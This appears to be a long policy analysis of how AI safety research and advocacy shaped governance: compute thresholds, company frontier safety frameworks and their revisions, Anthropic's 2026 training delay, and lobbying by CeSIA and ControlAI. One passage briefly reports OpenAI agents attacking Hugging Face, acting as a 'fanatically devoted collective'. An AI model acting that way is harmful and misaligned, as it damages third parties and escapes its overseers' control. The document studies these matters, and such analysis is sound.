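In its August 2022 description of the programme, Open Philanthropy said it would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". It also said that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect fellows to hold any particular worldview. Horizon's later web page omitted the line about shared interests. The 2022 description suggests that the founders hoped to attract people who shared their concerns, but it doesn't show that they rejected anyone else.

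A Horizon fellow's effect on an office depends largely on whom the office would have employed otherwise. If the alternative was nobody, or a company's lobbyist, the fellow probably improved the office's decisions. If the fellow took the place of an expert on discrimination or privacy, the fellow may mainly have changed which problems the office worked on. Critics have a stronger case that fellows influenced priorities than that they shaped particular laws, since none of the reporting traces a clause to a fellow. Publishing each fellow's source of funding would be easy and would answer the complaint about secrecy.

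Critics also suspected that the network was helping leading AI companies, because licences would burden smaller rivals and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. He promised that any returns would go to charity, and in 2025 he transferred his stake to his charity, according to the Washington Examiner. But the network and Anthropic did not always agree. Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, publicly opposed licensing in June 2023 because it looked "like picking winners".

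### What survived the revocation

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, and its reporting requirement ended. The requirement had barely taken effect, since no publicly available model had passed its threshold of 10^26 operations by September 2024, according to ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* Given how few models were covered, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is generous in crediting the order with proving that governments can administer such reporting, though it notes that nobody tested whether the reports were accurate or complete.

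The testing work lasted longer. The order had required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidelines for red-team tests, and NIST's new AI Safety Institute took on much of this task. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety", but kept it open, so government staff could still gain experience testing advanced models. Its funding was less secure, and supporters were still lobbying Congress for more in April 2026.

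People outside government also retain knowledge. Matheny and Alstott took what they had learned in the White House to RAND, which could then advise officials on the order. Horizon's fellows in Congress worked for members of both parties, and those offices did not lose their staff when the presidency changed hands.

The order contained the first computing threshold of this kind to take effect, according to LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024 with a threshold of 10^25 operations, low enough to cover some models already in use. California's legislature passed a bill that combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a minimum cost of $100 million, but the governor vetoed it. In 2025 the state enacted a narrower law with the same 10^26 threshold.

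California's laws repeat the order's slightly unusual phrase "integer or floating-point operations", so their drafters very probably copied it from the order or from a text based on it. The European figure is weaker evidence of the order's influence, because European officials chose a different number and could have taken the idea from the same researchers.

The threshold has spread, but critics doubt that it measures danger well. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls 10^26 arbitrary and argues that small models trained on well-chosen data can also be at the frontier. Sara Hooker of the AI company Cohere found no clear scientific support for using computing power as a proxy for risk. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety laws, accepted that the measure was imperfect but told ABC News it was "sort of the best thing we have".

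A fixed threshold also becomes outdated quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the computing used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, which means a tenfold increase in 20 months. A threshold set well above the computing used for any existing model would soon cover most new models from the leading companies.

Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* offers a better explanation for the compute threshold's popularity, which is that officials need a simple way to tell which models to watch. A number is also easy to copy into another law. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). Few legislatures have the staff to write a new definition for each bill.

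The revocation resulted from a change of government and marked a change of policy regime, but the two changes did not fully coincide. Trump's arrival ended the federal reporting rule but did not close the testing centre or affect the laws of Europe and California. Federal policy changed again during his presidency, when he signed an order in June 2026 that led to a voluntary system for reviewing advanced models before their release.

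## Safety frameworks inside AI companies

President Biden's order could require a company to report its test results, but not to hold back a model that did badly. In a policy dated 19 September 2023, six weeks before he signed the order, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar documents, now usually called frontier safety frameworks.

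AI companies' safety frameworks all require the developer to name in advance the abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon, and to test for them. If a model has such an ability, the developer has to strengthen its safeguards before going further. Companies publish these frameworks, sometimes with acknowledgements, so the idea behind them is easier to trace than most ideas in government. But executives still decide in private when to train and release their models.

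### The evaluator and the first framework

METR, a non-profit group in Berkeley called ARC Evals until December 2023, tests what AI models can do when they act on their own. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposed that a developer's policy should state five things: which model abilities the developer could not yet handle safely, which safeguards it relied on, how it would catch warning signs, whether it would pause if the safeguards fell behind, and how outsiders could check all this.

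For example, a developer whose model could help with biological weapons would have to stop users from getting that help and stop thieves from stealing the model's weights. Until it could secure the weights, it should not develop further models with such abilities. METR hoped this approach would suit both people who wanted a moratorium on AI and people who thought the worry premature, since development would halt only if tests found a danger.

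Anthropic's policy drew on METR's framework, although the dates alone would suggest the reverse, because METR published its proposal on 26 September, a week after the policy took effect. In the policy's acknowledgements, Anthropic (2023) wrote that its commitments were "in the spirit of" a framework that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals (now METR) were developing, and thanked the group for "substantial advice and collaboration". In its announcement, Anthropic added that the framework had "inspired our approach".

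This is close to "smoking gun" evidence, because the organisation that made the decision named its source at the time. Companies have a reason to credit an independent evaluator, since outside input looks better than writing their own rules, but the credit here is specific. Anthropic set a threshold for self-replication at a 50 per cent success rate on a list of tasks, and said it had developed these tests in consultation with Christiano and ARC Evals.

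Christiano had worked with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, at OpenAI. He was also one of the first trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic's board had to consult before changing the policy. Jason Matheny of RAND was another. METR also thanked Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, for help with framing. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and joined the company in 2025. The case fits Carden's finding that personal links matter, but these links also make it harder to separate METR's ideas from those of Anthropic's own staff.

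Anthropic modelled the policy's "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs) loosely on the American government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the models of 2023, and ASL-3 covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Advice on protecting the model weights came from a forthcoming RAND report.

The idea of testing for dangerous abilities was also widely shared by then. In May 2023, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues had argued in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that developers should use such tests to decide whether to train and release models. Its 21 authors included Christiano and staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. METR's main contribution was therefore probably to link test results to a promise to stop. Anthropic would very likely have run the tests without METR, but it is less clear that it would have made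 the promise publicly.

METR noted that a British minister and a California state senator were already talking about responsible scaling. Anthropic welcomed the British government's support for responsible scaling policies in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for Britain's AI summit that autumn. The company said it wanted every leading developer to have such a policy and wrote that "this motivated" the publication of its own. "This" could refer to the government's support or to the company's wish to set an example.

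### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The first versions had much in common.

| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | AI Safety Levels | Risk from "low" to "critical" in four subjects | "Critical Capability Levels" in four subjects |
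| Tests during training | At every 4-fold increase in effective compute | At every 2-fold increase | At every 6-fold increase, as an aim |
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training or delay release | No release above "medium" risk; no further development above "high" | Put the work on hold, or add further precautions |

The middle row is the best evidence of a shared origin. "Effective compute" counts better algorithms as extra computing power, so a company that doubles both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms quadruples its effective compute. A company could just as easily test its models once a quarter or before each release, so three companies are unlikely to have chosen this unit independently. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also both planned to test again after every three months of improvements to a trained model.

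It is harder to tell who copied whom, because AI researchers had used the term for years and often move between these companies. Google DeepMind wrote that its framework was informed by the broader conversation on "Responsible Capability Scaling", the British government's name for the idea. OpenAI announced the team behind its framework on 26 October 2023, a week before the British summit, for which the government had asked companies to set out their safety policies. Both companies may have taken the design from METR and Anthropic and the deadline from the British government.

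The companies agreed less about what to do when a model failed. Anthropic promised to pause, while Google DeepMind kept the option of adding precautions instead. This difference concerns the most demanding part of METR's proposal, and measuring METR's influence by counting frameworks would miss it.

### From Seoul to California

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. This was the core of the proposal METR had published eight months earlier, and it was now in a text that governments had organised. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the signing, so the summit probably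 affected the date.

By early 2025, METR counted 12 companies with published safety policies. Some had shown few other signs of interest in safety, and the summit explains their decision to publish better than any research paper does.

Legal duties came next. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, published in July 2025, that commits them to writing a framework with risk tiers and matching safeguards. A California law, SB 53, has required large developers since January 2026 to publish a framework and follow it, but it lets each company set its own thresholds.

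*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for the rules in Europe, California and New York. This is very probably right for California, because the state largely made an existing company practice a legal duty. The voluntary frameworks gave lawmakers a working example, as METR had hoped in 2023.

A law that punishes a company for breaking its own framework also gives it a reason to promise less. The blogger thezvi points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53, which it now keeps alongside its original policy. Breaking a promise that appears only in the original policy would therefore not necessarily break the law.

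### A late release and stronger safeguards

Research may have influenced a company's decision to adopt a framework, but the company may adopt it without changing what it does with a model.

In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned Dario Amodei, the chief executive, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was almost ready for release, might help people make biological weapons. Amodei delayed the release for more tests, although rivals were preparing their own models and he was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it. This account comes from Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which retells a Bloomberg report.

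The framework specified what staff had to determine, which was whether the model had reached ASL-3. If it had, and the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would have had to weaken the model or postpone it further. However, a careful company without a framework might also have spent a week checking, and the story reflects well on the people who told it.

Claude Opus 4, released that May, is a better case. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached the ASL-3 threshold for weapons, so it switched on the ASL-3 protections, including software that blocks dangerous answers and tighter security for the weights. Anthropic had committed to that level of protection in 2023, before the model existed, and had published more detailed plans in October 2024. The model got stronger safeguards than earlier ones because it did worse on tests that the company had promised to run. That July, OpenAI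 applied its own framework to ChatGPT Agent in much the same way.

Public fear of biological weapons might have pushed both companies to adopt some kind of filter anyway. The framework more clearly affected the timing, because Anthropic acted on a doubt without waiting for proof or an incident.

Anthropic (2026) lists the changes in every version of its safety policy. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, the company narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Until then, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but it made the standard easier to meet just before the company first had to meet it.

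In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one set of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. In the new version of its safety framework, it doubled the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushed tests were worse. The argument is fair, and the company was honest to report the lapses, but a framework constrains a company less when the company can rewrite it.

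### How the promise to pause changed

Anthropic publishes old versions of its safety framework, so an outsider can trace a single promise from one version to the next. It helps to compare the promise's triggering condition and its exceptions separately, because a company can leave the main commitment unchanged while widening the exceptions.

| Document | When to stop | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| METR's proposal, September 2023 | Dangerous abilities outrun the safeguards | Rivals' work is unacceptably risky and other remedies have failed; the company must admit that its own work is no longer safe |
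| Anthropic's version 1.0, September 2023 | The safeguards for the next level are not ready | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless rogue state, and only after consulting governments |
| Version 2.0, October 2024 | The safeguards would not keep catastrophic risk acceptably low | A rival passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards; Anthropic must acknowledge the danger |
| Version 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic is confident that rivals are keeping to the same standard, and it would fall short | None needed; Anthropic is free to pause but has not promised to do so alone |

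In the summary of version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. A footnote contained the exception for rivals. The big change came with version 3.0 in February 2026, when Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. It kept this division in version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

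Anthropic justified the change by arguing that a careful company that stopped alone would leave the lead to careless ones, which might make the world less safe. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. METR had raised the same problem in 2023 and proposed a similar exception, and in April 2025 OpenAI had reserved the right to adjust its safeguards to those of its rivals. Anthropic's rewrite was therefore partly in line with METR's ideas, but METR's version would have required a company using the exception to tell its employees, board and government that its systems posed an immediate danger. Anthropic made the exception its normal rule, so it no longer has to make that admission before continuing.

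Comparing texts can show what changed and when, but not why. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Under the old policy, crossing that threshold would have brought heavier duties. Given the timing, the company may also have changed the rule partly because those duties were about to apply.

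Although version 3 weakened parts of the framework, it added regular Risk Reports on all of Anthropic's models. Outside experts must review some of these reports, and in April 2026 the company gave its trust the power to approve the reviewers. The influence of research is also still visible in the text. For the most dangerous models, Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", a phrase that almost certainly comes from the RAND researchers who defined that level. But this is one of the recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic has not promised to follow on its own.

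### The training delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company would spend the time on security and on alignment, which is work to make the model behave as people intend. It would extend the delay if it had not made enough progress by January.

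Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models and moved technical staff to safety work. The company also began setting up new computing systems to protect its model weights, and said it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to help develop its successors.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents these steps as voluntary, not as requirements of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Still, the delay resembles METR's 2023 advice that a developer unable to secure its weights should wait before building more capable models. Anthropic's staff had worked with that idea for three years, so conceptual use is plausible. But the weights are also among the company's most valuable property, and it would want to protect them even if nobody had written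 about AI safety.

Research has a clearer place in Amodei's public argument. His earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), argued for slowing down because AI was speeding up AI research and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer. He linked to METR's investigation of the attack when he described the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective". He also wrote that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. By his account, he changed his mind more because of the models than because of the old arguments, although METR's work affected how he understood what the agents had done.

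METR also had researchers inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. On 5 November it reported that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The published report cannot have caused the delay that Anthropic disclosed to investors on 26 October, in the filing for its stock market listing. But executives could have learned of the findings while the researchers were still at the company. As with Imperial's Report 9, the publication date is weak evidence of when the findings reached decision-makers.

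Anthropic's two accounts of the delay also differ. In the filing, the company gave only one purpose, to protect its weights and intellectual property from theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Five weeks later, Amodei also gave alignment as a reason. The company may have told investors only the reason that mattered most to them, or it may have added alignment as a purpose later. An outsider would need internal planning documents to know which.

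Outsiders also cannot check the original schedule. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the November date and that the company alone will judge when its safeguards are good enough. Its author still believes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk is a good reason to accept that there was a delay, but not that safety was the only cause. The public record might look much the same if new computers had arrived late.

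METR's influence on how companies let outsiders monitor them is easier to see. In September, Anthropic promised outside evaluators such as METR access similar to an employee's, but thezvi reports that they have received less. OpenAI widened its monitoring of its own AI agents after METR reviewed it in October 2026.

### Reputation, customers, regulation and staff

A company might do all this without caring about the research. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". On this view, Anthropic talks about danger to get rules that would burden its competitors. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, disagreed and judged the company's leaders sincere.

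AI companies have a commercial interest in safety, whether or not their concern is sincere. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident at any leading AI company could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay, but this is poor evidence that investors reward caution, because index funds had to buy the stock that day.

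A company's concern for its reputation explains its public promises better than its costly acts. *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months. If Anthropic did this for safety, the delay was expensive for a company that only wanted to look responsible. But, as with the training delay, only people who work for the company know when the model would otherwise have gone on sale.

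There is less evidence that customers drove the first framework. When Anthropic published it, it assured customers that the framework would not change how they used Claude or disrupt its products. Large customers may since have come to expect such policies, as they expect security certificates.

Expected regulation explains well when companies published their frameworks. Anthropic's first policy cited government proposals in Britain, Europe and the United States, and other companies published around summits. Expected regulation explains the contents less well, because no government had a detailed scheme to copy in 2023. Europe and California later required frameworks, and companies signed further promises in a White House accord in September 2026. After that, the existence of a framework was no longer evidence that research had persuaded anyone.

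Amodei puts most weight on recruitment. He writes that many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become more interested in the practice "almost without fail". He offers no figures, and the story makes his strategy look good. Thezvi adds that applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much the practice mattered to them.

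Research and pressure from employees are largely compatible explanations, because many of these employees read the research and some of them wrote it. In late September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A framework gives such people an agreed list of dangers to cite when they object. Without the minutes of the meeting, nobody outside the company can tell whether they cited it, or whether their managers would have listened without it.

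## Private memos in Paris and briefings for British lawmakers

Governments seldom credit advisers as openly as Anthropic did when it thanked METR by name in its first safety policy, so groups that brief officials about AI usually have to describe their own influence. Two European groups have done this at length. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) mostly writes to individual officials in private, while ControlAI, a British campaign group, briefs lawmakers one at a time and asks each to take a public position. Both want governments to prepare for AI systems that people cannot control.

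### CeSIA's private advice

A co-founder of CeSIA wrote in 2026 that about 70 per cent of its work is invisible to outsiders and consists of private memos and letters, each meant for a single policymaker. He had moved from technical research into policy two years earlier.

He describes three ways to handle a meeting with an official. Newcomers with technical training often use what he calls the "bazooka", delivering a prepared message whatever the official wanted to discuss. A "useful assistant" first finds out what the official is working on that month, then sends a short note or arranges an introduction, even on a subject that matters little to CeSIA. In the note, the assistant might point out that a measure is politically safe because another official document already contains the idea. Weeks or months later, the official may call with a question closer to CeSIA's concerns. By then the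 assistant has become a trusted adviser and can speak more frankly.

An aggressive campaigner can annoy one member of a large parliament and still try the next, but CeSIA's co-founder thinks that in France only two to four people in the executive really matter for AI policy, and they all know each other. French voters elect the president directly, and the president appoints a prime minister who usually has no seat in parliament. In Britain the prime minister comes from Parliament and needs its support, so ordinary members have more leverage. The European Union has also already passed the main AI law, which leaves French lawmakers less to decide. The co-founder would still assign a third of his staff to briefing lawmakers if CeSIA were three times as large.

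### The Hiroshima questions

CeSIA's most testable claim, made by the co-founder, is that it ensured a revision of the OECD's reporting framework for AI companies would add questions on whistleblower protection and on the thresholds at which severe risks become unreasonable. The framework is a list of questions for companies to answer in public. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs it under the Hiroshima AI Process, an initiative of the G7 group of rich democracies.

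Comparing the old and new lists shows whether the questions are there, but it is much harder to establish who put them there. The companies' Seoul commitments of 2024 had already described "severe risks posed by a model or system, unless adequately mitigated" as intolerable beyond a threshold. The co-founder describes the new Hiroshima question in the same 11 words, with "unreasonable" in place of "intolerable". CeSIA could have proposed the question, but so could anyone who had read the Seoul text. California had included whistleblower protection in its 2025 AI law, so that idea was not distinctive either.

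Borrowing wording from Seoul is a sensible tactic for a helpful adviser, because governments had already accepted it. It also makes the adviser's influence hard to prove. An unusual phrase like "deep synthesis" can be traced, but a careful adviser avoids such phrases. To trace the question to CeSIA, an investigator would need CeSIA's private comments and the OECD's successive drafts.

If CeSIA did add the questions, it achieved instrumental use on a small scale. The framework is voluntary, and companies can answer vaguely. Other claims are harder to check. The co-founder believes CeSIA was the first organisation to present the danger of losing control of AI at three major international institutions, which he cannot name publicly, though he offers proof in private.

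### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI had no contacts in the British Parliament when it started. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes more than 150 meetings she held for the group between September 2024 and February 2026, usually with a colleague. Of these, 140 were first briefings, 126 with lawmakers and 14 with only their staff. About 42 per cent of the sample were MPs, 35 per cent sat in the House of Lords, and 22 per cent belonged to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

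ControlAI asked the lawmakers to support a short statement. It says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security. It also urges Britain to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. Several MPs and staffers warned the group that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win. After 40 or 50, lawmakers began introducing ControlAI to their colleagues.

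*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author, reports that the campaign statement had 125 supporters by 5 May 2026. That is good evidence that politicians had misjudged what other politicians would sign, although the wording made it easier to sign. The sentence about extinction only reports what other people have said, and the last sentence asks the government to keep its own promise. Like CeSIA, the campaigners had started from something officials already accepted.

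Two debates in the House of Lords followed in January 2026, and ControlAI writes in its impact report for 2025 that it "led to" them. The evidence is stronger for the second debate, on 29 January. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked about an international moratorium on superintelligent AI and thanked ControlAI for its support, and Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, also thanked the group, according to *Superintelligent AI* (2026) in Hansard, the official record of Parliament. The opening question on 8 January quoted a warning from the head of MI5 about AI systems that might evade human control, so that debate had at least one other source.

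ControlAI also helped with legislation. In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel, one of its supporters, tabled an amendment to a cybersecurity bill with the group's input. The amendment would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and 11 other MPs from three parties sponsored it with him. In September Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. ControlAI drew up the bill, according to *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, a news report by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

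Here the draft and the parliamentary text are both public. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* opens with a prohibition on the "development, deployment, and operation" of superintelligent systems. Stan (2026), *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, quotes Parliament's version, which has the same words without the second comma. The origin of a clause is rarely this clear. But Sobel used a procedure that lets any backbench MP propose a law, so the match shows that ControlAI influenced Sobel, not that it influenced the government. Such bills rarely pass, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described this one as unlikely to get far.

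### What the British government did

Ministers were unmoved for most of this period. In the January debate on a moratorium, a minister replied that Britain could best protect itself by leading the world in developing and deploying AI (Hersey, 2026, *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*). Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July. On 11 September, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to support Sobel's bill and to seek an international agreement during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The government said the bill was not the right approach.

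Burnham changed his tone on 30 November, when he told a committee of MPs that AI had reached a tipping point and announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair.

| What ControlAI or its supporters wanted | The government's position by 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Binding regulation of the most powerful AI | Asked companies to be open and to work with its AI Security Institute; announced no general AI bill |
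| Emergency powers to shut down AI systems | Had rejected a "kill switch"; planned a different amendment to the cybersecurity bill, on whether it should cover government services |
| A ban on superintelligence | Had declined to support Sobel's bill |
| An international agreement through the G20 | Promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" to keep humans in control of AI |

The last row is the closest match, but it is weak evidence, because a prime minister who was worried about AI and about to lead the G20 would very likely have thought of using the G20 anyway.

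Other events also explain the timing better. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, mentions a letter from the AI Security Institute, Burnham's calls with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, but not ControlAI or the lawmakers' letter. That omission means little by itself. The dates matter more, because ministers had resisted through two years of briefings and then acted within days of the attack. A commentator quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* likewise thought it had taken the attack and the institute's letter to get Burnham "truly exercised".

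The institute's letter was expert advice to a single decision-maker, and Burnham then asked the institute to publish it. The letter came from a government body with its own laboratory results, an authority that an outside group would find hard to match. It was also fairly cautious. By Burnham's account, the institute believed but was not certain that AI could outrun people's ability to control it (Associated Press, in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026)).

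ControlAI can still argue that its work helped, because a prime minister whose own MPs had been raising the subject for a year may have taken the letter more seriously. This would be conceptual use, and no public evidence confirms it or rules it out.

### Access against pressure

A private adviser can get a question into an official document with one good memo, while a campaigner may need the support of 100 lawmakers to get any answer from a minister, even a refusal. But the adviser loses that access when the official leaves. Emmanuel Macron cannot stand again in France's presidential election in spring 2027, so CeSIA may soon have to replace most of its contacts.

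Britain's change of prime minister was a partial test of the argument that public support lasts longer. ControlAI had briefed Starmer's office and, according to its *Campaign Statement*, given Downing Street a full draft bill. Whatever those contacts achieved, the campaign still had the support of more than 125 lawmakers at the end of July, according to *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026). A general election would be a harder test. The Conservative Environment Network, which had more than 130 MPs at its peak, was down to 49 after its party's defeat in 2024. ControlAI's supporters come from several parties, which should protect it from a loss on that scale.

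A more serious worry is that private advice rewards people for telling officials what they already believe. CeSIA's co-founder counts citations of its recommendations in official documents as one of his main measures of success. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI objects that officials cite the language they were ready to accept anyway. The influence of Chinese scholars who anticipate their leaders' speeches is hard to measure for the same reason.

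The co-founder himself gives evidence for this. About ten organisations, most of which had publicly called for limits on AI, wrote a joint submission to an international consultation that named no specific risk, because they feared that an official who disagreed about one danger would stop reading. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, then declined to sign and sent its own submission that specified the risks. It had earlier removed the page about risks from its website to look more institutional, which he now considers a mistake.

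He mainly criticizes campaigners for seeking a moratorium while neglecting modest measures that could pass, such as transparency rules and compulsory incident reports. Burnham's November plans support him on this point. The four principles Burnham proposed include openness about risks, quick incident reporting and checks by independent experts, but no ban. ControlAI's demands may have made these measures look moderate by comparison, though that is a guess.

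The two strategies are also compatible. Whittlestone's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* recommends making better arguments, finding policies that serve a government's other aims, and having proposals ready for when interest rises. ControlAI mostly does the first and CeSIA the second. In Britain, interest rose in November because of an attack.

### Who corrects a private memo?

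The co-founder's account opened with a list of important events in AI governance and said that CeSIA was in some of the rooms. A critic who works in the same French circles doubted that CeSIA had caused the events. The co-founder replied that he had posed the list as open questions, and that outside pressure might have created the conditions for insiders to succeed. He claimed credit outright for only a few results, such as the Hiroshima questions, and said the public could already check these or would soon be able to. He also edited the account to say that CeSIA had been absent from the vast majority of the rooms.

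The critic accepted most of this but raised another objection, that nothing corrects bad work when it is invisible, because it attracts no criticism, produces no visible failures and damages nobody's reputation. If only three or four officials matter, one group's poor memo could also make them stop listening to other groups, which might never learn why. The critic wanted advisers to keep working inside government but to explain openly what they believe and why.

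The co-founder had already answered a related worry about inexperienced people playing politics. He said that the useful-assistant approach was meant to avoid this and that CeSIA takes advice from people who know politics well. Those habits should prevent some mistakes, but they would not reveal any that still happened. Checking the successes would not reveal them either, because a published document doesn't show whether a memo annoyed an official. The exchange itself supports the critic, since the co-founder corrected his account of CeSIA's role because someone objected to the published version, and private memos don't get that public scrutiny.

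### How a success rate can flatter

ControlAI's work is public, but its figures also need care. In lgonza's assessment, about 48.5 per cent of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. That rate leaves out everyone who ignored or refused the invitation, and people who agree to an hour on AI are probably more sympathetic than those who don't. ControlAI had held just over 160 meetings. Even if all of them had been first meetings with people who had not yet signed, the rate would give only about 78 signatures:

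0.485 × 160 ≈ 78

So more than a third of the 125 supporters probably signed for some reason other than a briefing, such as a colleague's example or an email. This fits García Martínez's description of support spreading between colleagues, but it means that the briefings can't be credited directly with the whole total.

The campaign's calculated speed depends on the start date used. Lgonza counts 16 months from December 2024, or about eight supporters a month. García Martínez dates the first requests to September 2024, which lowers the rate to about six a month.

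Lgonza also compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and places it at or near the top for speed. That ranking depends on counting peers and members of the devolved legislatures. About 46 of the 125 lawmakers were MPs, or roughly 35 a year. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, was faster, signing up 87 MPs in about 12 months. ControlAI's result may still be more impressive, because the People's Pledge had a wealthy chairman, a sympathetic press and majority public support.

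The assessment discloses that its authors belong to a community that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff founded. It recommends that donors give the group more money, but it also includes a figure unfavorable to the group. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, ministers held at least 530 recorded meetings about AI with the industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI.

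### Evidence to record in advance

Most of these doubts arise because the groups described their influence after they knew the results. An organisation could prevent some of these doubts by making a written record before it knows the results.

The simplest record is a dated log of every memo and briefing, with the recipient, the exact change requested, what the official's draft said at the time and who else was asking for the same thing. The log has to include failures, because getting two suggestions into the Hiroshima list would be impressive if CeSIA had made only two, but much less so if it had made 40.

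Before each request, staff could also record the estimated chance that the government will do what is asked anyway. Suppose, with invented figures, that an adviser makes ten unrelated requests, each with a 20 per cent chance of happening without the adviser. About two should then succeed. If six do, luck is a poor explanation, because six or more would succeed by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. An adviser who wants to look influential will guess low, so a former official with no stake in the result should make the estimates.

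An organisation cannot publish a private memo to prove its date, but it can publish the memo's cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a standard program computes from the file. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly work out the text from the string. If CeSIA posted the hash on the day it sent a memo and released the memo five years later, anyone could run the program and confirm that the text had not changed. Leaving a copy with a lawyer in a sealed envelope would serve the same purpose.

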